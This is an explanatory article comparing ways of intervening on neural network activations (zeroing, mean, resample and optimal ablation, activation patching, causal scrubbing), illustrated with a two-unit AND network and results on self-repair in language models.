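# Interventions on internal representations in neural networks: zeroing, noise, learned masks, null-space projection and tensor-product edits compared

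## What is an intervention on an internal representation, and what can it show?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers. An intervention on an internal representation deliberately changes one of those lists while the network is running. Researchers let the network finish its calculation from the altered numbers, then compare the output with the one it gives without the change. Neuroscientists do something similar when they infer what a brain region does from the deficits that follow damage to it. In an artificial network, though, researchers can read and set every number exactly and repeat the run as often as they like.

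Interventions are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field want to know which information a network relies on, such as whether a language model represents that a subject is plural and uses that information to choose the verb form. They can fairly easily show that the network's internal representations contain the information, but they need an intervention to show that the network uses it. There are several kinds of intervention, and their results do not always agree.

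### Representations and probes

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Each number in the result is an activation, the slot that holds it is a unit or neuron, and the whole list is an activation vector. A forward pass is one run from input to output. Here, a representation is the activation vector that a network computes for one input at one place, which may be a whole layer, a single component, or one position in a text.

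Most current language models are transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's effect on it as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because both modules only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the modules have added so far. An experimenter can therefore alter the stream itself, or alter a single module's output before it is added to the stream.

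Researchers usually find out what a representation contains by training a probe on it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and predicts one class if the sum is above zero and another if it is below. To build a probe for grammatical number, a researcher collects representations of many sentences, labels each as singular or plural, and fits w and b to the labels. If the probe classifies new sentences accurately, the representation contains information about number that a weighted sum can extract.

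A successful probe shows only that information about a feature can be decoded from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They draw on philosophical accounts in which a pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can be wrong. A probe provides evidence only about the first condition.

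*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three digits, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its three middle units compute i + j, i + j + k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe trained on the first unit will recover i + j perfectly, but that unit has no effect on the output because its output weight is zero. Replacing its 3 with any other number leaves the output at 6. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the probe that the network adds two digits, stores the subtotal and then adds the third.

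The example is contrived, but a single case is enough to refute the general claim that a network must be using whatever a probe can find in it. How often trained networks contain information that a probe can find but the network doesn't use is an empirical question, and such cases are easy to find. In *pyvene*, a paper about a software library for interventions, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Sarah walked because", which the model had to continue with "he" or "she". A linear probe for gender scored 100% at almost every component they tried. They also trained an intervention to flip the pronoun by swapping one direction of the representation between a prompt with a man's name and a prompt with a woman's. This intervention was effective at a much sparser set of layers and positions.

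In an experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had given the wrong one, about 37 times the rate of guessing. The paper treats this as evidence that the answer was "present but not used". The result is also consistent with a model in which the right answer influenced the output but was outweighed by something stronger, and a probe cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

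A representation can also affect a model's prediction when probes find little information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers (transformers that process an image as a sequence of patches) that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the representations of the patches that show objects flipped predictions, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes read the count easily from these patches, but swapping their representations no longer affected the prediction.

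### The general form of an intervention

Let h be the representation a network computes at some point. An intervention replaces h with a modified version, g(h), and everything later in the network runs on g(h). All the methods have this form, but they differ in which part of h they change and what they put in its place.

Wu and colleagues' library treats these choices as separate settings. In one example, GPT-2, an early language model, reads the prompt "The capital of Spain is", and the experimenter picks three numbers in the output of the first layer's MLP at the third token. She can set those numbers to zero. Setting them instead to the values they take when the model reads "The capital of Italy is" requires a small change to the code but answers a quite different question.

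Other methods use a different g. Adding noise adds a random number to the old value. Learning a mask uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, to find which parts to change. Projection removes one direction from the vector, typically the one a linear probe responds to, and keeps the rest. Tensor-product editing treats the vector as a sum of structured pieces and swaps one of them.

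Projection does not fit easily into the standard theory of causal models, where intervening on a variable means replacing the mechanism that determined it. Such a replacement cannot change a quantity spread over several units while keeping whatever else those units hold. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore generalises interventions to maps that take the old mechanism and return an edited version of it. For most purposes, g(h) is a good enough picture of these maps.

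### A two-unit network for AND

The methods are easier to compare on a network whose every number fits on the page. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, supply one as the running example for distributed alignment search, their method for learning which directions of a representation to swap. The network computes logical AND. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, it has two hidden units, and it applies no nonlinear function between them and the output:

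h1 = 0.940p − 0.342q

h2 = 0.342p + 0.940q

O = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The network's answer is "true" if O is above 0 and "false" otherwise. (The odd-looking weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is simply the input rotated by that angle.)

| p | q | h1 | h2 | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.08 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.52 | false |
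| 0 | 1 | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.20 | false |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |

The network's answers are right on all four inputs. Each unit depends on both p and q. Turning p on raises h1 by 0.940 and h2 by 0.342, while turning q on lowers h1 by 0.342 and raises h2 by 0.940. On these four inputs, h1 is above 0.3 exactly when p is 1, so a probe that used only h1 would classify p without error. Someone relying on that probe could easily miss the effect of q on h1 and conclude that the network stores p in h1.

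### Swapping in a value from another input

The interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, tests that conclusion using two inputs, a source and a base. The experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the value at the chosen place, then runs the network on the base input, replacing the value at that place with the recorded one.

Before doing this, she needs a prediction from an algorithm that the network might be carrying out. The obvious candidate stores p in one variable and q in another, and outputs true if both are true. Suppose that h1 stores p, the base is [0,1] and the source is [1,1]. The swap should then change p from 0 to 1 and leave q at 1, so the answer should become "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.598 while h2 stays at 0.940, which makes O equal to −0.26, so the answer is still "false".

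The swap failed because p contributes 1.282 to the output, 0.940 through h1 and 0.342 through h2, and the swap brought over only the share in h1. Geiger and colleagues conclude that although the network behaves perfectly, the algorithm is not a faithful description of it under this assignment of variables to units. On the other fifteen of the sixteen pairs of base and source, swapping h1 gives the output the algorithm predicts, so someone who tried only a few pairs could easily have missed the failure. The assignment is at fault, because a different division of the same two-number vector makes every swap match the algorithm's prediction. Distributed alignment search is a way to find that division.

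An experimenter can also set a unit to any number she chooses. The same paper sets h1 to 1.34 on the input [0,1], which gives O = 0.48 and the answer "true". But 1.34 is larger than any value h1 takes on the four real inputs. A value from a source run is at least one the unit sometimes takes, though its combination with the other unit's value may be new.

### Removing information and setting it to something else

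One can test whether a network uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing if the network's behaviour suffers. An intervention with this aim is called an ablation. Finding out how the network uses the information requires setting it to a different value and checking whether the behaviour changes in the way that value implies.

Geiger and colleagues (2021) imagine another network that adds three digits, and the hypothesis that a location L inside it holds the sum of the first two. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, replacing L's value in the base run with its value from the source run gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L held only the first digit, the result would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the complete total, the result would be 15, and if the network ignored L, it would stay at 6. The swap separates all four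 possibilities, while ablating L would spoil the sum in three of them. With an adder, one could perhaps tell those three apart by the size of the error, but most networks that people care about output a word or a class, and a wrong word or class often gives no such clue.

Representations in language models also encode several kinds of information at once, and an ablation affects all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. If ablating a component ruins the answer, the component may have mattered for any of these. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest fixed. Swapping in activations from the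 Italian version of the prompt changes the language, while swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" changes which fact the model has to retrieve. Each swap can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so if both prompts are about places, it misses the components that detect this.

### Necessary and sufficient

Researchers often report that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. They treat ablation as the test of necessity. To test sufficiency, the experimenter runs the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, replaces the component's value with its value from an input that has the information, and checks whether the behaviour returns.

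Swaps can serve both purposes, depending on their direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call an input "clean" if it produces the behaviour and "corrupted" if it does not. Writing corrupted values into a clean run is called noising, though it need not involve random noise, and it shows what the behaviour depends on. Writing clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising, and it shows what is enough to restore the behaviour. The two are not symmetric, though it is easy to assume they are.

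The AND network shows that they are not. With [1,1] as the clean input and [0,1] as the corrupted one, noising h1 lowers O from 0.08 to −0.86, and noising h2 lowers it to −0.26. Either change removes the answer "true", so both units count as necessary. Denoising h1 in the corrupted run gives −0.26, and denoising h2 gives −0.86. Neither restores "true", so neither unit is sufficient. A researcher who only denoised one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the hidden layer plays no part in the task.

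Heimersheim and Nanda draw the same lesson from a hypothetical circuit, a subset of a network's components that together produce a behaviour. If component C becomes active only when both A and B are active, noising finds all three and denoising finds only C. If A or B alone is enough to activate C, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C, because noising either A or B leaves the other to activate C. Real models contain such redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads later in the model restore part of the lost effect, about 70% in one measurement. A necessity test will therefore underestimate the importance of the original heads.

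Even with a greedy search, denoising fails to find both inputs to an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works through such a search, which restores components one at a time and drops each one whose restoration changes nothing. If the search tries A first, restoring A has no effect because B is still corrupted, so the search discards A as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring B then has an effect, so the search keeps B. If the search tries B first, it keeps only A.

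The test for sufficiency also doesn't match the definition, which requires the component to act alone. In the test, everything else keeps running, and the patched value may already contain much of other components' work. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer, which combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but this hardly shows that the neuron does the job by itself, since its clean value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

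### Ablation as a switch

Causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system, explains how much an ablation can establish. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe any ablation experiment with a model of three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a switch Z. When Z is 0, Y is whatever the network would normally output for X. When Z is 1, Y is still the normal output, except on inputs where the concept being removed should matter. For those inputs, the experimenter specifies a degraded output beforehand. For example, removing the concept "dog" from an image-captioning network should degrade only the captions of pictures with dogs in them. The ablation succeeds if the real network, with the chosen activations removed, matches this model on every input.

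That standard is demanding, since an intervention that damages the whole network fails it, as does one that has no effect. But the model has no variable for the concept. In the model, "dog" is only present or absent. The model doesn't specify different values the concept could take or what the network would do if the value changed. As the paper points out, an ablation can therefore provide evidence about whether a network uses a concept, but not about how the network uses it.

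For the AND network, a switch on h1 could represent that disturbing h1 changes the output on [1,1] from "true" to "false", but not that h1 carries most of p's influence and a negative share of q's, which one would need to know to predict the failed swap. The switch is 0 when the activations have the value that the input would give them and 1 when they have any other value, so the model gives no reason to prefer replacing them with zero rather than an average or a random number.

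## What does setting an activation to zero test?

The simplest way to remove an activation from a network is to set it to zero. If performance then drops, researchers conclude that the network needed that activation. Geiger and colleagues trace this reasoning to lesion studies in neuroscience. The analogy is imperfect because destroyed tissue sends no signal, while the next layer of a network still uses the zero as an input value.

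Researchers zero activations at several scales. Zeroing a neuron removes its term from the next layer's weighted sums. Zeroing one of the heads in an attention module stops that head from adding anything to the residual stream. Zeroing the whole module's output leaves the stream unchanged, so h′ = h + Attn(h) becomes h′ = h. Zeroing a token's whole vector is much more drastic, because it deletes everything the stream has accumulated at that position.

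Treating a drop in performance as the contribution of the zeroed part requires two assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that a zero activation represents the part's absence. The second is that the rest of the network doesn't change its contribution in response.

### Zero does not always mean absence

On the input [1,1], the AND network has h1 = 0.598, h2 = 1.282 and O = 0.08. Zeroing h1 gives 0 + 1.282 − 1.8 = −0.52, which changes the answer to "false". By this measure, h1 contributes about 0.60 to the output.

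We can add 3 to both hidden units and change the output bias, the constant at the end of the formula, from −1.8 to −7.8. The new bias cancels the extra 6, so O stays the same on every input. The shifted units also carry the same information about p and q. But zeroing the shifted h1 gives O = 0 + 4.282 − 7.8 = −3.52, so the measured importance of h1 rises sixfold to 3.60.

| Intervention | O, original network | O, shifted network |
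|---|---|---|
| None, on [1,1] | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Zero h1 on [1,1] | −0.52 | −3.52 |
| None, on [0,1] | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Zero h1 on [0,1] | −0.86 | −3.86 |
| On [1,1], give h1 its value from [0,1] | −0.86 | −0.86 |

On [0,1], zeroing h1 raises O in the original network but lowers it in the shifted one, so even the direction of the effect depends on the offset. If we subtract 0.598 from h1 and correct the bias, h1 is already zero on [1,1], and zeroing it has no effect. If we add 3 to h1 alone, h1 appears more important than h2 on [1,1], although h2 appears more important in the original network.

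With an offset of c, zeroing removes h1 + c. Only h1 varies with the input, so c carries no information about it. Removing c still damages the output because the output bias depends on c. The swap in the last row avoids this problem because the old and new values contain the same offset.

Trained transformers can also have arbitrary offsets. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed at the positions it attends to, with weights that sum to one. Adding a constant to all those vectors therefore adds the same constant to the head's output, and a bias later in the module can cancel it. In a model with biases in both places, such as GPT-2, the training objective doesn't require the offset to be zero.

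Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale on which one can see what zeroing does. They take two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and record a unit's activation on each, a and a′. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing a by any value v then amounts to a dose:

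λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is +1 if the unit keeps its own value and −1 if it takes its value from the other prompt. At a dose of 0, the unit sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two prompts, so 0 is the right dose for removing only this distinction. Zeroing the activation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which is 0 only if the two activations are symmetric around zero.

For h1 on the pair [1,1] and [0,1], m is 0.128 and Δ is −0.940, so zeroing is a dose of −0.27, a little past the midpoint. In the shifted network, m is 3.128 and the dose is −6.66, far beyond a complete swap. Ahmad and colleagues restrict their main claim to doses between −1 and +1, where the unit's activations are ones it takes naturally.

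Zero is a more reasonable replacement value for some units than for others. Many networks use neurons that output 0 whenever their input is negative. Such a neuron may output 0 on most of the network's inputs, so zeroing it on the rest puts it in its usual state. The nonlinear function also fixes where zero is, so zero doesn't depend on an arbitrary offset.

Training can also expose a network to zeroed activations. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, and stochastic depth skips whole layers, so later layers learn to work without them. This only applies to the kinds of components removed in training, so a network trained with missing neurons may never have run with a missing layer.

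Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, built zeros into training more deliberately. Alongside its ordinary weights, their small eight-block transformer learned a mask that kept the k most relevant units for each input and zeroed the others. The training loss was the sum of the errors with and without the mask, so the same weights had to work both ways. They wanted a more interpretable model rather than a fairer ablation, but the model's later layers still received many zeros during training. However, the mask zeroed the units it scored as least relevant, and researchers doing ablation studies are usually more interested in the most relevant ones.

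Dropout exposes the network to zeroed activations during training, but, as Ferrao and colleagues note, it also encourages redundancy, because a network that may lose any unit does better if it doesn't depend too much on one. Dropout may therefore make the first assumption safer and the second less safe.

### The rest of the network may compensate

The AND network can't be used to test the second assumption, because it has no components between its hidden units and its output that could react to a change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested it on a Chinchilla-family language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and recorded the logit of the model's preferred next token. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

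They measured each layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is what its output adds to the logit if every other component stays as it was. They calculated this by applying the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into logits, to that layer's output alone. Its total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the layer and let later components respond. They ablated using the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts instead of zeros, but the assumption about the rest of the network is the same.

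For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effects of all later layers again after each ablation.

In the examples the researchers show, ablating an attention layer that promoted the leading token made the direct effect of one attention layer a little further on much larger, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLPs, which lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. When the researchers ablated middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

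The responses were also quite regular. At layer 23, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of that compensation came from the MLPs. For every layer after the thirteenth, the slope was below one, so on average the later layers did not fully restore the logit.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to explain why the total effect can be small. Let the output be y = x + f, where x copies an input u and f is a later component that responds to x. Suppose u is 5. In a network with self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u and 5 otherwise, so the output is 5 + 0 before x is zeroed and 0 + 5 after. In a network with erasure, f always equals −x, so the output is 5 − 5 before and 0 + 0 after. Zeroing x doesn't change the output of either network. But with self-repair, x supplies the intact network's whole output, while with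 erasure, f cancels x's contribution.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The component may do little, but another part of the network may also take over when it is removed, or may already have been cancelling its effect. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, an automated search that ranks components by ablation effect will tend to underrate the most important ones.

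Backup behavior does not require dropout, because the Chinchilla model shows it and was trained without dropout or stochastic depth. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout produced the backup heads they saw in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so rewards robustness, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in several model families, using text from the whole training distribution instead of one kind of prompt. They also found self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. On some prompts the later components overcorrected, producing more than the head's original effect.

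Part of the repair came from the rescaling step before the output, which divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number makes everything else count for more, without another component taking over the head's role. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally suppress what the head promotes.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses Rushing and Nanda's measure, which one can write as a sum:

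change in logit ≈ −(direct effect) + self-repair

If a head contributes 2.0 directly and later components restore 1.4, the ablation shows a loss of only 0.6. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* applies the formula to one head while a model is being fine-tuned to identify the recipient in sentences with two names. The repair for that head grew roughly linearly with training before its behaviour changed abruptly. A shrinking ablation effect during training therefore doesn't show that the head itself is doing less.

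Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already working against the ablated component, so the apparent repair may not be a response to damage. They call such a component a counterweight. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit and a counterweight always subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by 0.6, which is the head's correct net contribution, but this doesn't show that the head itself adds 2.0. If the compensating component were instead a true backup, acting only when the head is ablated, the head's net contribution in the intact network would be 2.0, and the same measurement of 0.6 would be far too low.

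A single ablation cannot distinguish a counterweight from a backup, but a series of doses can. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then jump, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, changed the dose there, and measured how much a later component r supported the verdict:

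E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of r's contribution that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the slope, which is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of the response range.

This supports the counterweight account for these components, although most smooth curves would have predicted the intermediate doses well, because those doses lay between the fitted ones. The researchers also chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so this evidence is too narrow to establish their claim that self-repair has one explanation. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in their models, but Rushing and Nanda studied other models on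 much more varied text.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small language model. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copied tokens suppressed less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left. A second experiment removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads did not contribute more in that experiment, so a missing direct input does not explain their response to removing the retrieval heads entirely.

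### Zeroing one token, or all the others

An experimenter can also test whether one part is sufficient by zeroing everything else. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this with punctuation. Earlier work had suggested that language models gather information about a sentence at its full stop.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short reasoning problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The possible answers were true, false and unknown, and the models reached 93% to 96% accuracy. They then intervened on one layer at a time. To test whether the full stops and question marks were necessary, they zeroed the whole vectors of those tokens and left all others unchanged. To test whether they were sufficient, they kept those vectors and zeroed all the others.

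In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. From layer 7 to layer 11, the model still answered well with nearly all other tokens zeroed. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's.

The results for GPT-2's question mark may reflect its position rather than its role as punctuation. In the example, it is the last token, and models of this kind usually produce their answer from the last position. If the fine-tuned GPT-2 does too, any token in that position would be necessary in the last layers, and probably sufficient. This objection applies less to the full stops, which were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, far from the output.

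In layer 4, the two tests gave results that are hard to reconcile. GPT-2 did well when the question mark was the only token left, but badly when the experimenters zeroed only the full stops, leaving the question mark and all the words in place. When they kept the question mark and restored more of the words, accuracy gradually fell. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark.

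Restoring zeroed tokens can make the answers worse, which should not happen if zeroing only removes information. A zeroed token still occupies its position, and attention heads give some attention to every position they can attend to, including those with zero vectors. In GPT-2, the rescaling step also adds a learned constant to the vector, so even a zeroed position transmits something. Zeroing most of a prompt therefore gives the next layer an unusual input, and what one learns about the question mark from that input may not hold for the intact prompt.

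Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the first full stop's vector with the one from another prompt. At layer 4, DeepSeek then answered in line with the other prompt in about 60% of cases, compared with about 20% at the layers before and after. This is better evidence than zeroing could provide that the full stop carries the content of its sentence. In the zeroing experiments, they tested only punctuation tokens, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from losing punctuation and how much from zeroing that many positions.

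### Matched random controls

Almost any large enough change will damage a network, so to show that a particular set of neurons matters, the experimenter should also zero other sets that resemble it in everything except the property of interest. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, for example, Zhou (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. Zhou selected 256 neurons that responded differently to frightening and neutral scenes, and zeroed them while the model named the emotion in new pictures. The share of frightening pictures that the model recognised fell by 0.129, about nine pictures out of 70. Recognition of the other three classes hardly changed.

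On its own, this could be what happens when anyone disables 256 neurons in a model of this kind. Zhou therefore drew four families of controls, 20 times each:

- random neurons, to match the number;
- random neurons with the same number in each layer, to match the depth;
- neurons in the same layers with similar average activation, to match how much signal the zeros remove;
- neurons found by repeating the whole selection with shuffled emotion labels.

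The last of these checks the selection procedure as well as the neurons, since a search through many thousands of neurons will always find some that seem to fit the labels. All four families had average effects close to zero, and the observed drop lay outside the range of each. With only 20 draws per family, the smallest p-value Zhou's formula can give is 1/21, or 0.048, and each comparison gave exactly that. Pooling all 80 draws lowered the p-value to 0.012. Zeroing the same neurons made no significant difference when the model assessed earthquake damage to buildings, so the controls support a claim only about recognising fear in pictures.

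Another control makes a change of the same size in the same layer but shuffles its entries. Zeroing h1 on [1,1] changes the hidden layer by (−0.598, 0). Changing it by (0, −0.598) instead also gives O = −0.52, because the output adds the two units with equal weight. The damage from zeroing h1 on this input therefore reflects the size of the change and nothing specific to h1.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran this control on image classifiers that mix information between image patches using both attention and another method, called Mamba. They replaced each mixing block's output with its average and measured the drop in accuracy. They then compared it with the drop when the entries of that same change were shuffled, using ten shuffles and 50,000 images. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled ablations reduced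 accuracy almost equally, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points.

The control can detect content when there is more of it. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the real ablation of a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version did. The two kinds of model are not quite comparable, because removing a block lowers MambaVision's accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, so any difference there would probably be small.

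The small damage from removing a single block is misleading. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded much less, so the blocks jointly carry something that removing them one at a time doesn't reveal. For neighbouring pairs, however, shuffled changes reproduced most of the compounding, as long as both blocks received the same shuffle, which kept their changes aligned.

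## Does it matter what value replaces the removed activation?

Zero is only one of the values that a researcher can put in place of an activation. Let A(x) be the activation that a component computes on input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's output on x when the experimenter holds that component at a. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the main choices of a:

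- zero ablation: a = 0
- mean ablation: a = E[A(X′)]
- resample ablation: a = A(X′)
- optimal ablation: a = the constant that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

X and X′ are two independent random inputs from the task, E is the average over such inputs, and M(X) is the intact network's output. L is a loss that is larger when the two outputs differ more.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the input, A(x) = μ + δ(x). Zeroing the head removes both, so it tests what happens when the head is off. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), so it tests whether the task depends on how the head's output varies between inputs. Resampling replaces δ(x) with the deviation from another input, so later layers receive values that are normal for the head but don't match the current input. Optimal ablation replaces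 a component's output with the constant that gives the best performance, so it tests how well the network can do the task when that component provides no information about the input.

Unlike zeroing, the other three ablations give the same result whatever a unit's offset, because their replacement values shift with it.

### Four replacements for h1

In the AND network, h1 takes the values 0.598, 0.940, −0.342 and 0 on the four inputs, so its mean is 0.30. The mean of h2 is 0.64.

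| Replacement | O on [1,1] when replacing h1 | Accuracy when replacing h1 | Accuracy when replacing h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | −0.52 | 75% | 75% |
| Mean | −0.22 | 75% | 75% |
| Value from a random input | 0.08, 0.42, −0.86 or −0.52 | 81% | 69% |
| Best constant | 0.18 (with 0.7) | 100% | 75% |

With h1 set to zero or to its mean, the network answers "false" to everything, which is right for three of the four inputs. With resampling, two of the four possible draws keep the right answer on [1,1]. But on [0,1], using the value of h1 from [1,0] raises O to 0.08, and the network wrongly answers "true", an error that the other methods don't cause.

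Holding h1 at 0.7 keeps every answer right because h2 alone can separate [1,1] from the other inputs. h2 is 1.282 on [1,1] and at most 0.940 on the others. Any constant between 0.52 and 0.86 works for h1. No constant works for h2, because h1 is higher on [1,0] than on [1,1], so any constant that makes [1,1] "true" also makes [1,0] "true".

Both units are therefore necessary under zero or mean ablation, but only h2 is necessary under optimal ablation. These results are compatible because the network as trained needs a fairly large value from h1 but no information from h1 about the input. On [1,1], h2 falls 0.52 short of the threshold, and the intact network relies on h1 to make up the difference. Zero and the mean are both too small to do this. A constant of 0.7 is large enough, and using it on every input is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 1.8 to 1.1. The need for a large value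 matters for explaining how the network reaches "true", but someone who wants to know which information the task requires, or which units could be pruned, should care more that the network doesn't need h1's information.

The result also depends on the loss. Here the loss is the number of wrong answers, and 0.7 is one of the constants that reduce it to zero. If the loss were the squared change in O, the best constant would be the mean, so optimal and mean ablation would be identical in this network.

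### Resampling under a hypothesis

Resampling from all inputs tests the claim that a component's value doesn't matter for a task. Researchers usually want to test a more specific claim, such as that a component stores p and nothing else that matters. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests such claims by resampling only from inputs that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable.

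A researcher who says that a component doesn't matter usually means that it encodes nothing relevant to the task. The network may still need the component's values to stay in their usual range, so replacing them with enormous numbers could do harm. Redwood Research argues that resampling is the most direct test of the researcher's claim, because it keeps the values in their usual range but breaks their connection with the current input. Zero and mean ablation also remove the variation in the values, which in effect replaces the network with a slightly different one. For example, if a backup component switches on whenever another component's output is close to its average, mean ablation will trigger the backup, while resampling usually won't.

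The hypothesis pairs parts of the network with variables in a simpler algorithm. Suppose it pairs component A with whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. This is true of both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each part in the hypothesis, it picks a random input on which the paired variable has the same value as on the current input. For parts that the hypothesis leaves out, it picks any input. It makes all these replacements in the same run, and the researcher compares the average loss with that of the intact network.

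One hypothesis about the AND network is that h1 stores p and h2 stores q. On [1,1], h1 can then come from [1,1] or [1,0], and h2 from [1,1] or [0,1]. Three of the four combinations give "true". The fourth, h1 = 0.598 with h2 = 0.940, gives O = −0.26 and is the same combination that made the interchange intervention fail. On the other three inputs, every combination gives "false". The scrubbed network is right in 15 of 16 cases, compared with 13 of 16 under the hypothesis that h1 doesn't matter.

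A false hypothesis can thus get a nearly perfect score, so researchers have to decide what score is high enough to accept a hypothesis. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent to permit only swaps that should make no difference and yet accept hypotheses that lose some performance.

They applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On their scale, 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly permuting the labels. Two partial versions of their explanation recovered 88% and 84%. The full version was more specific, which allowed more replacements, and it recovered 72%.

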